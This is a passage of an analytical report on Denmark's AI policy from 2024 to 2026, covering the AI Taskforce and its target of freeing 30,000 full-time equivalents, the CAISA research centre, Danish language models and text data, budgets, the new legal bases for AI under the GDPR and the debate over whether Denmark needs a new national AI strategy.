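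Finansministeriet's *Aktstykke nr. 78* (2024), a funding request to parliament, sets out how the work is organised. Ministries, KL and Danish Regions lend staff to a secretariat, which answers to a board of the ministries' top civil servants and the directors of the two associations. Above the board is a political committee with the finance minister, the digitalisation minister and the chairs of KL and Danish Regions. The bodies that have to pay for and use the systems therefore have a say from the start, but opposition parties are not represented.

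The AI Taskforce was to start by setting targets, including how many full-time equivalents AI could free up by 2030 and which sectors should begin. It was then to propose specific systems that could meet the targets. It was also to identify organisational, technical and legal barriers and, if necessary, suggest changes to the law. This last task was the government's main response to the legal problems, so any rule changes would have to wait for another investigation.

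The budget was DKK 10.2 million a year from 2025 to 2027, enough for a secretariat but not for introducing AI across the public sector. The government, KL and Danish Regions were to find money for the systems in later economy agreements. They also agreed that politicians should, as far as possible, decide how to use the savings, so a department that saved time might not keep the resources it freed up.

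One of the document's examples is an AI system that checks whether building applications are complete, so that people get a faster answer about a new carport. Copenhagen had planned and then abandoned a similar system in its signature project.

### The Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Society

The second initiative was a research centre to advise companies and authorities on using AI responsibly. It would combine technical advice with knowledge of AI's social, political, cultural and ethical consequences. Its researchers would also do independent work on generative AI, such as how to reduce errors and misinformation.

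Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Aktstykke nr. 95* (2024) names the University of Copenhagen to lead the centre, with Aalborg University, Aarhus University, the Technical University of Denmark and the IT University as partners. The centre was to work closely with the Pioneer Centre for AI, which does basic research and has DKK 354 million for 2021 to 2034 from the state and private foundations.

The government argued that the centre was needed to get more companies to use AI. According to Statistics Denmark, 28% of companies used AI in 2024, up from 15% in 2023, when the EU average was 8%. Among companies using AI in 2024, the most common uses were producing text or speech (64%) and analysing text (61%), which suggests that chatbots and similar tools drove much of the growth.

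According to the document's chart, 63% of companies with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 24% of those with 10 to 49. The accompanying text gives a figure of just over one in ten for the smaller companies. The chart is more credible, because most companies are in the smallest group and the overall figure could hardly reach 28% if so few of them used AI.

The centre received DKK 50.7 million, more than any of the other initiatives, but most of it came in 2025. Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Præsentation af § 25 på FFL 26* (2025) shows a grant of DKK 36.6 million that year, then DKK 6.1 million in 2026 and DKK 3.1 million in 2027. The 2025 grant was so large because of a one-off DKK 30 million from the research reserve. Unless the centre saved some of it or found other funding, it would have to shrink soon after it opened.

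### Danish models and Danish text

The last two initiatives dealt with language. American companies train most large language models, mainly on English text. About six million people speak Danish, so there is much less Danish text to train on. The government said that models may work less well in Danish, for example when a doctor dictates patient notes, and that they may carry American values and traditions into Danish settings. It did not cite tests of how well existing models handled Danish, so the size of the problem is hard to judge from the document.

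The third initiative was a secure platform where companies and authorities could develop and train models. A group called Danish Foundation Models would run it. Its members are three universities (Copenhagen, Aarhus and Southern Denmark) and the Alexandra Institute, a non-profit technology institute that receives the money on the group's behalf. The plan was to build small models for specific purposes, such as clinical research or answering citizens' questions, and release them for free.

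Small models were a realistic choice because the platform had DKK 30.7 million, far too little to compete with American companies' general models. Small models can also be useful even if the large ones handle Danish well. An authority can check a model more easily if it knows what the model was trained on, and it need not send personal data abroad if it runs the model on its own machines. Such transfers had already caused problems in Copenhagen's signature project.

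Under the fourth initiative, the government would release Danish text that anyone could use to train AI. The first texts were to come from the National Archives, the Royal Library and parliament, although only the first two appear in the funding request from the same day. The Agency for Digital Government would publish the texts on sprogteknologi.dk, the catalogue that remained from the 2019 strategy.

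Much of the text already existed, but three problems limited its use. Some was not in a format developers could use. Some was under copyright, and a library can own a copy of a book without having the right to let others copy it for training. Some could contain personal data, which an authority may not simply publish. Personal data is an especially difficult problem with open data, because copies cannot be recalled once others have downloaded them.

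The government began with text that was already open and said it would look into buying the rights to copyrighted material. A separate agreement on entrepreneurship had set aside DKK 30 million a year to make public data free, and some of that money could be spent on text. Foreign companies could use the released text on the same terms as Danish ones. American models might therefore get better at Danish, which would help Danish users but weaken the case for building Danish models.

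### The money

The new initiatives had a combined budget of about DKK 133 million, from three sources:

| Initiative (DKK million) | February agreement, 2024–2027 | Research reserve, 2025 | AI Taskforce funding, 2025–2027 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Taskforce | – | – | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Society | 20.7 | 30.0 | – | 50.7 |
| Platform for language models | 20.7 | 10.0 | – | 30.7 |
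| Danish text data | 21.1 | – | – | 21.1 |
| Total | 62.5 | 40.0 | 30.6 | 133.1 |

The total leaves out DKK 3 million for setting up the AI Taskforce in 2024.

The February agreement gives DKK 61 million, while the December document gives DKK 62.5 million. The difference is almost certainly a price adjustment, not new money. The agreed amounts were DKK 11 million for 2024 and then 18.7, 20.3 and 11 million for the next three years. Digitaliserings- og Ligestillingsministeriet's *Præsentation af § 25 på FFL25* (2024), which uses 2025 prices, lists the last three amounts as 19.3, 20.9 and 11.3 million. Adding the DKK 11 million for 2024 brings the total to exactly DKK 62.5 million.

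As in 2019, the ministry asked parliament for only the first year's money and left the rest to later budgets. The funding was safer this time because every party had agreed to the full four-year sum, whereas the 2019 strategy had depended on a reserve that disappeared after an election.

### Reception at the launch

The initiative's DKK 133 million was less than business groups had hoped for and only about half of the public money that Dansk Erhverv had called for in 2023.

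The government answered that the four initiatives were only part of its work on AI. Wammen said that much was already under way and that the government would now concentrate on what really made a difference. The ministry had added up AI projects across 18 ministerial areas, for a total of more than DKK 1 billion. But this total includes any project in which AI plays a part, even some that were still ideas, and the ministry did not say what period it covered or how much of the cost was for AI. The 2019 strategy had also appeared alongside larger sums that were only partly for AI.

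The AI Taskforce, which was not part of the February agreement, drew the strongest political criticism. On 12 December, four of the parties behind that agreement voted against the DKK 3 million to set up the taskforce: Liberal Alliance, the Socialist People's Party, the Red-Green Alliance and the Alternative. A majority of the Finance Committee approved the money.

The three left-wing parties explained their vote in a note to Finansministeriet's request. They considered it unrealistic and undemocratic to aim to save thousands of full-time equivalents before anyone had examined the consequences. They also did not want civil servants to judge the systems alone. They argued that gains from public IT projects often arrive late or not at all, and that municipalities and regions could come under financial pressure if the government budgeted for savings in advance.

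Only one of the 40 signature projects had reported a saving in full-time equivalents, which gave them some support. But the December document did not contain a savings target to vote on, as the AI Taskforce still had to propose one.

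## Carrying out the 2024 initiative, and the call for a new strategy

The 2024 initiative left its biggest question, how much labour AI should free in the public sector, to the AI Taskforce. The target was still pending at the end of April 2025, when Alexander Ryle of Liberal Alliance, one of the parties that had voted against the taskforce's start-up money, noted press reports that it was due in the first quarter. In Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Svar på spørgsmål fra Alexander Ryle (LA)* (2025), the digitalisation minister, Caroline Stage, replied that she expected it soon.

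### The target of 30,000 full-time equivalents

The goals came in June 2025, in Taskforce for Kunstig Intelligens' *Mere tid til det vigtige* (2025) ("More time for what matters"). The vision is that AI should give public employees, citizens and companies more time for what is important. The government, KL and Danish Regions committed themselves to five targets:

1. AI frees at least 50 million hours, or at least 30,000 full-time equivalents, across the public sector by 2035, with a significant share of this by 2030.
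2. At most 20% of authorities name unclear or outdated law as a significant barrier to using AI where it could create value.
3. At least 80% of authorities use AI in 2030, where it makes sense.
4. Citizens and companies find that AI has made it easier to deal with the public sector.
5. Public employees find that AI supports them in their work.

The taskforce was asked to estimate how many full-time equivalents AI could free by 2030. It gave a number for 2035 instead, and for 2030 it said only "a significant share", which is too vague to check. It was also asked which sectors should begin, but it named types of task instead: documentation, planning and day-to-day operations. This focus on administrative work matches what the evaluators of the signature projects had advised.

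The taskforce did not explain how it arrived at 50 million hours, which equals 30,000 full-time equivalents at about 1,670 hours a year each. The target depends on the three parties removing the barriers to AI, mainly the legal ones. Copenhagen's signature project had saved five full-time equivalents, and no other signature project reported a saving in those terms.

Employers had published higher estimates. Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen of the Socialist People's Party cited a Boston Consulting Group estimate of almost 56,000 full-time equivalents by 2035 in a question reproduced in Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Svar på spørgsmål fra Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen (SF)* (2025). The Confederation of Danish Industry had estimated 55,000. The taskforce's target is a little over half of these figures, though being lower does not in itself make it better founded.

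Ursula Plesner and Lise Justesen, researchers at Copenhagen Business School, made the fullest criticism in *Staten taler om at fjerne 30.000 årsværk*. They wrote that it was unclear where the figure of 30,000 came from and unlikely that anyone could ever measure such a reduction. They quoted the chief executive of Odense municipality, who had compared the exercise to the game "think of a number". They also noted that a 2022 government strategy had promised that new technology would free up 10,000 full-time equivalents.

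Their main worry was that authorities would cut staff before the technology worked. When the Capital Region introduced the electronic patient record Sundhedsplatformen, it dismissed about a sixth of its medical secretaries because it assumed the system could do their work. But the secretaries had also coordinated treatment and checked quality. Productivity fell, according to the national auditor, and the hospitals had to rehire administrative staff.

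Plesner and Justesen also cited the signature projects. By February 2023, only one in seven of the finished projects had led to a system in use. That figure was out of date when they wrote, since the count in spring 2024 was six out of 22. The newer figure is better, but it is still a weak basis for a target of this size.

Bech-Nielsen asked whether the government planned to budget for savings before it had achieved them. Stage (2025) answered in *Svar på spørgsmål fra Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen (SF)* that freed resources should go where they create the most value, sometimes to relieve labour shortages and at other times to raise quality or serve other priorities. She did not rule out budgeting for the savings in advance, which the left-wing parties had feared when they voted against the taskforce's funding.

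### What the taskforce has funded

By June 2025, three projects had received a total of DKK 40.6 million. One uses AI to find bone fractures, another plans routes and shifts in health and elderly care, and the third transcribes speech in the same two fields. They received an average of DKK 13.5 million, nearly three times as much as a signature project. The aim was to spread mature systems rather than invent new ones.

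The evidence on savings from AI is still thin, as route planning shows. The taskforce cited Varde and Lemvig, two municipalities in western Jutland, as places where AI suggests efficient routes for home-care staff. Thomas Jul, chief executive of KMD, which sells IT systems to municipalities, said in August 2026 that Lemvig had freed up staff this way and that every other municipality should copy it. But Plesner and Justesen had repeatedly seen planning systems that needed extensive manual correction. One manager in psychiatry spent far more time fixing the AI's shift plans than it had taken to make them by hand. Neither side gave figures for hours saved or lost. An independent before-and-after count in a few municipalities would settle much of the disagreement and should come before a national rollout.

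The taskforce also set up an expert group of 14 people, including managers from Danske Bank, the energy company Norlys and the pension company PFA. This partly met the Digitalisation Council's wish for private companies to take part. The taskforce wrote that it did not know all the answers and would have to accept some risk of mistakes and wrong priorities.

It is unclear how many hours the three projects have freed. In June 2026 a new government promised to continue the taskforce's large-scale projects but did not name any new ones.

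### The research centre, the language models and the text data

The research centre is now called the National Centre for AI in Society (CAISA). *Kompetencer til fremtidens digitale Danmark* (2026), by the union DM and the industry association IT-Branchen, cites a CAISA survey of small and medium-sized companies. In the survey, 66% of the companies said they used AI, but only 10% had built it into their internal processes or the services and products they sell.

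That suggests most use still consists of employees working with separate tools. It does not show whether companies or authorities have used the centre's advice, though providing advice was the government's main reason for setting up the centre. The centre was due to get a much smaller state grant in 2026.

Less is known about the two language initiatives. When the OECD described them in 2025, it listed their budgets and plans but no models, datasets or users. It is unclear how much of the promised text developers have used, how many companies and authorities have since used the models from Danish Foundation Models, and how those models compare with the large American ones in Danish. Without that comparison, the platform's assumption that existing models serve Danish users poorly remains as untested as it was in 2024.

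Political attention seems to have shifted. In the AI chapter of its 2026 programme, the new government wrote about helping to develop European language models and making public data more accessible, but it did not mention the Danish platform or the release of Danish text.

### A legal basis, one field at a time

The taskforce had promised to work on new legal bases so that authorities could use AI in everyday work, not only test it. The first result was an order dated 1 February 2026, which gives municipalities a legal basis for using personal data with AI in employment services (KL, *Ny AI-hjemmel til kommunernes behandling af personoplysninger i beskæftigelsesindsatsen*). It fills the gap that Datatilsynet had pointed out in 2022, but it came too late for the four signature projects in employment, which had all ended. Municipalities had less than four weeks over Christmas to comment on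 the draft, which KL received on 10 December and answered on 5 January (KL 2026).

Ældreministeriet, the ministry for the elderly, then drafted a law that would let the minister set rules for developing and using AI in elderly care, with a proposed start date of 1 July 2026. A rule like this might have helped Køge, which abandoned its warning tool for lack of a clear legal basis. The ministry left the Data Ethics Council, which dates from the 2019 strategy, off its list of bodies to consult, but the council sent in a response anyway (Dataetisk Råd, 2025). It is unclear whether the law took effect as planned.

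Making separate rules for each field is slow. In a response to the European Commission's proposals for simpler digital rules, KL explained that Danish authorities need such rules because of the GDPR. Under the GDPR, a public body can usually process data for a task in the public interest only if national law supports it, whereas a company can often rely on its own legitimate interests. KL wanted the GDPR itself to include an explicit legal basis for public bodies' use of AI, so that each country would not have to write its own.

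Küçüksu and Olsen described a "digital graveyard" of projects held back by legal uncertainty. They compared Denmark with Norway and Finland, which have both updated their general administrative laws to allow automation. They argued for a Danish framework law that would gather the legal basis for all sectors and set principles for proportionality and transparency.

The government chose a general law too. Its first draft would let authorities develop and use AI with personal data without a separate legal basis in the law for their own field. The Danish College of General Practitioners (DSAM) objected to the draft's breadth in its *Høringssvar vedr. udkast til forslag til lov om udvikling og anvendelse* (2026), because one rule would cover everything from routine administration to the analysis of sensitive health data.

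The objection is serious. Datatilsynet holds that the more intrusive the processing, the clearer the legal basis must be. A rule broad enough to cover both mail sorting and a tool like Køge's could be too vague for the second. Authorities would then have a secure basis for less intrusive systems but still need special rules for the ones that caused the most legal problems.

Digitaliseringsstyrelsen published a revised draft, *Forslag til lov om offentlige myndigheders og organers udvikling og anvendelse* (2026), on 14 September 2026, with comments due by 12 October. Datatilsynet planned to examine what had changed since the first round, according to Telecompaper's *Denmark publishes draft bill on use of AI by public organisations*.

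The ministry revised the draft after the first round of criticism, but David Ulrik Kristiansen, founder of the consultancy Mimer Cybersecurity, was not satisfied. In Computerworld's *Ekspert* (2026), he called the draft dangerous and said that it "invites unlawful practice" because its requirements for human control when AI supports casework are not clear enough. The 2019 strategy had treated human control as a condition for using AI in the public sector, so a law that leaves it vague would give up one of the few firm ideas in Danish AI policy. It is unclear how the ministry responded to this second round of criticism, or whether the bill had reached parliament by December.

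Enforcement of the EU's rules was also incomplete. A Danish law published by Retsinformation lets authorities enforce the AI Act's bans, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that Denmark had still not appointed a national supervisor when further rules began to apply in August 2026.

### Outside assessments and the use of AI

The main outside review is the OECD's country note on how Denmark has followed the EU's Coordinated Plan on AI, a joint plan by the European Commission and the member states. The OECD based the note on a survey and interviews from 2024, so it is closer to an inventory than to an independent evaluation. The OECD credits Denmark for its research and for cooperation between the state and private foundations. The largest example of this cooperation is Gefion, an AI supercomputer that received DKK 600 million from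 the Novo Nordisk Foundation and DKK 100 million from the state's investment fund. The combined DKK 700 million is more than five times the budget of the 2024 initiative.

The OECD found that the 2019 strategy had no central monitoring, only evaluations of individual projects, which fits with the missing yearly evaluations. The OECD puts the strategy's budget at DKK 260 million for 2019 to 2022, probably the original DKK 60 million plus the DKK 200 million fund for signature projects. Denmark reported no AI initiatives in transport, one of the strategy's four priority sectors. In agriculture, another priority sector, the state runs a large development programme but could not say how much of it goes to AI.

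Danish companies have taken up AI quickly. By February 2026 they ranked first in the EU for AI use, according to Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Redegørelse om Danmarks Digitale Udvikling 2026* (2026).

The ranking is weak evidence of the effect of government policy. Companies can buy AI tools themselves, and the share using AI had already nearly doubled in 2024, before any of the four initiatives could have made a difference. CAISA's 66% covers only small and medium-sized companies, so it is not directly comparable with the official figures, but CAISA's much lower figure for integrated use is a reason to interpret the first-place ranking cautiously.

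The taskforce wants 80% of authorities to use AI by 2030. Progress towards this target is harder to judge because the taskforce did not say how many authorities used AI in 2025.

### A new government and a merged ministry

Denmark held a general election in March 2026, and a four-party coalition took office in June. Its programme, Statsministeriet's *Det politiske grundlag for firkløverregeringen*, is the first Danish government programme with a chapter on AI. The chapter's title, "A strategic and balanced approach to artificial intelligence", resembles that of the 2024 initiative, but the tone is more worried. The government wrote that AI had created fundamental doubt about whether information can be trusted, and that it would change work and education deeply and permanently.

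Its growth estimate was also more modest. The government estimated that if AI adds 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth, Denmark could be DKK 30–60 billion richer after ten years. IT-Branchen's 2024 estimate was DKK 230–290 billion.

The main new measure is an "AI acceleration fund" to pay for the rollout of selected systems in the public sector, where many signature projects had run out of money. The chapter does not give the size of the fund. The government also promised:

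- a general legal basis for authorities' use of AI
- a plan for using digital assistants widely in the welfare state
- a voluntary digital health assistant for citizens, ready by 2028 at the latest
- more supercomputer capacity, bought together with foundations
- an "AI driving licence", offered with civil society organisations
- a national strategy for AI in schools and education.

It repeated the target of at least 30,000 full-time equivalents, but this time without a year. Employees are to take part in the work.

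The new government merged the Ministry of Digital Affairs into the ministry for research and education. Denmark had had a minister with digitalisation in the title since 2022 and a separate ministry for it since August 2024. Stage, who lost her post, objected at the handover. "Digitalisation is not a niche area," she said, and she thought it wrong to reduce the field to a hyphen in a larger ministry, according to Computerworld's *Caroline Stage kritiserer ministeriesammenlægning* (2026). Her successor and party colleague, Christina Egelund, disagreed, arguing that AI lies where research and digitalisation meet and that students already use it every day.

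Both views have merit. The merger puts CAISA and the universities that run it under the same minister as the AI Taskforce. But the taskforce's hardest problems are in hospitals, job centres and elderly care, where Egelund has no more authority than Stage had. In 2024, business groups asked for the prime minister to lead the work, and the merger did not make that more likely.

Egelund's first priorities were education and computing power. In July, after examiners at Copenhagen Business School had warned about students' use of AI, she called a strategy for AI in education a main priority (B.T.'s *Minister vil have strategi for brug af kunstig intelligens på uddannelser* (2026)). In August she offered Danish investment in "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres the EU wants to build, and was open to having them in Denmark (Computerworld's *Christina Egelund åbner for AI-gigafabrikker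 på dansk jord* (2026)).

She explained her reasons at an industry conference on 25 August, which Computerworld covered in *Digitaliseringsminister Christina Egelunds AI-visioner for Danmark* (2026). She said that infrastructure would be expensive, but that the alternative was to be customers in other people's shop. She thought the public sector had been thorough and perhaps cautious, and that it was time to get going.

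### Does Denmark have an AI strategy?

At the same conference, Christian Thrane of the telecoms company TDC said that Denmark must have an AI strategy. Eight days earlier, Stig Ørskov, who heads the World Association of News Publishers and used to run one of Denmark's largest newspaper groups, had made the same demand more sharply. In *Skal Danmark virkelig være det eneste land på kloden uden en ai-strategi?*, Ørskov (2026) asked why politicians were dawdling over a national strategy when Denmark had done so much to lead in digitalisation. He found the government's analysis of the situation precise, which made the lack of action even stranger to him. As an example, he ridiculed the AI driving licence.

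Ørskov's headline claim that Denmark has no AI strategy is literally wrong, because the country published one in 2019 and the OECD treats the 2024 initiative as building on it. But he is right if a strategy means a current plan that sets priorities across society and funds them. The 2019 strategy lost much of its funding within a year, and by 2026 no government had updated it. The 2024 document consists of four initiatives funded until 2027. It has no goals for research or for particular industries, and its one major target came six months later and applies only to the public sector.

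The best argument against a new strategy is that Denmark already has enough plans. The AI Taskforce has its targets, and the government, KL and Danish Regions have closely tied their joint strategy for digitalising the public sector, *Den fællesoffentlige digitaliseringsstrategi 2026-2029*, to the Taskforce's work. A general legal basis and an acceleration fund would address two of the main reasons that signature projects failed, and both could be introduced without a new strategy.

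Kasper Lynge Jacobsen, chief AI analyst at Dansk Erhverv, came close to this view in Computerworld's *Regeringsgrundlaget er ambitiøst på AI* (2026). He praised the government for treating AI as a matter for society and not just for IT departments, but considered several of its proposals too soft to free 30,000 full-time equivalents. He wanted the acceleration fund to reward authorities that could show fewer errors, faster decisions or better service, not those that had merely bought a new model. He also wanted managers to take responsibility and authorities to measure results for the whole organisation, but did not ask for another taskforce or committee. He argued that if a caseworker saves half an hour a day, the real value comes only when the citizen gets a faster and better answer. This test is stricter than anything in the taskforce's targets, although Dansk Erhverv's members sell such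 systems and would gain from a quick rollout.

His proposals would improve public spending on AI, but only a broader strategy could settle questions such as whether Denmark should keep paying for its own language models or put the money into European ones. Those choices will be hard to put off for long because the funding for all four initiatives runs out in 2027.

The Danish government seems not to have published or scheduled a new national AI strategy by December 2026. Its work programme, a one-page list of priorities from schools to the electricity grid, does not mention AI. The government had promised a strategy for AI in education and a productivity commission that would also recommend how Denmark could become a strong AI nation.
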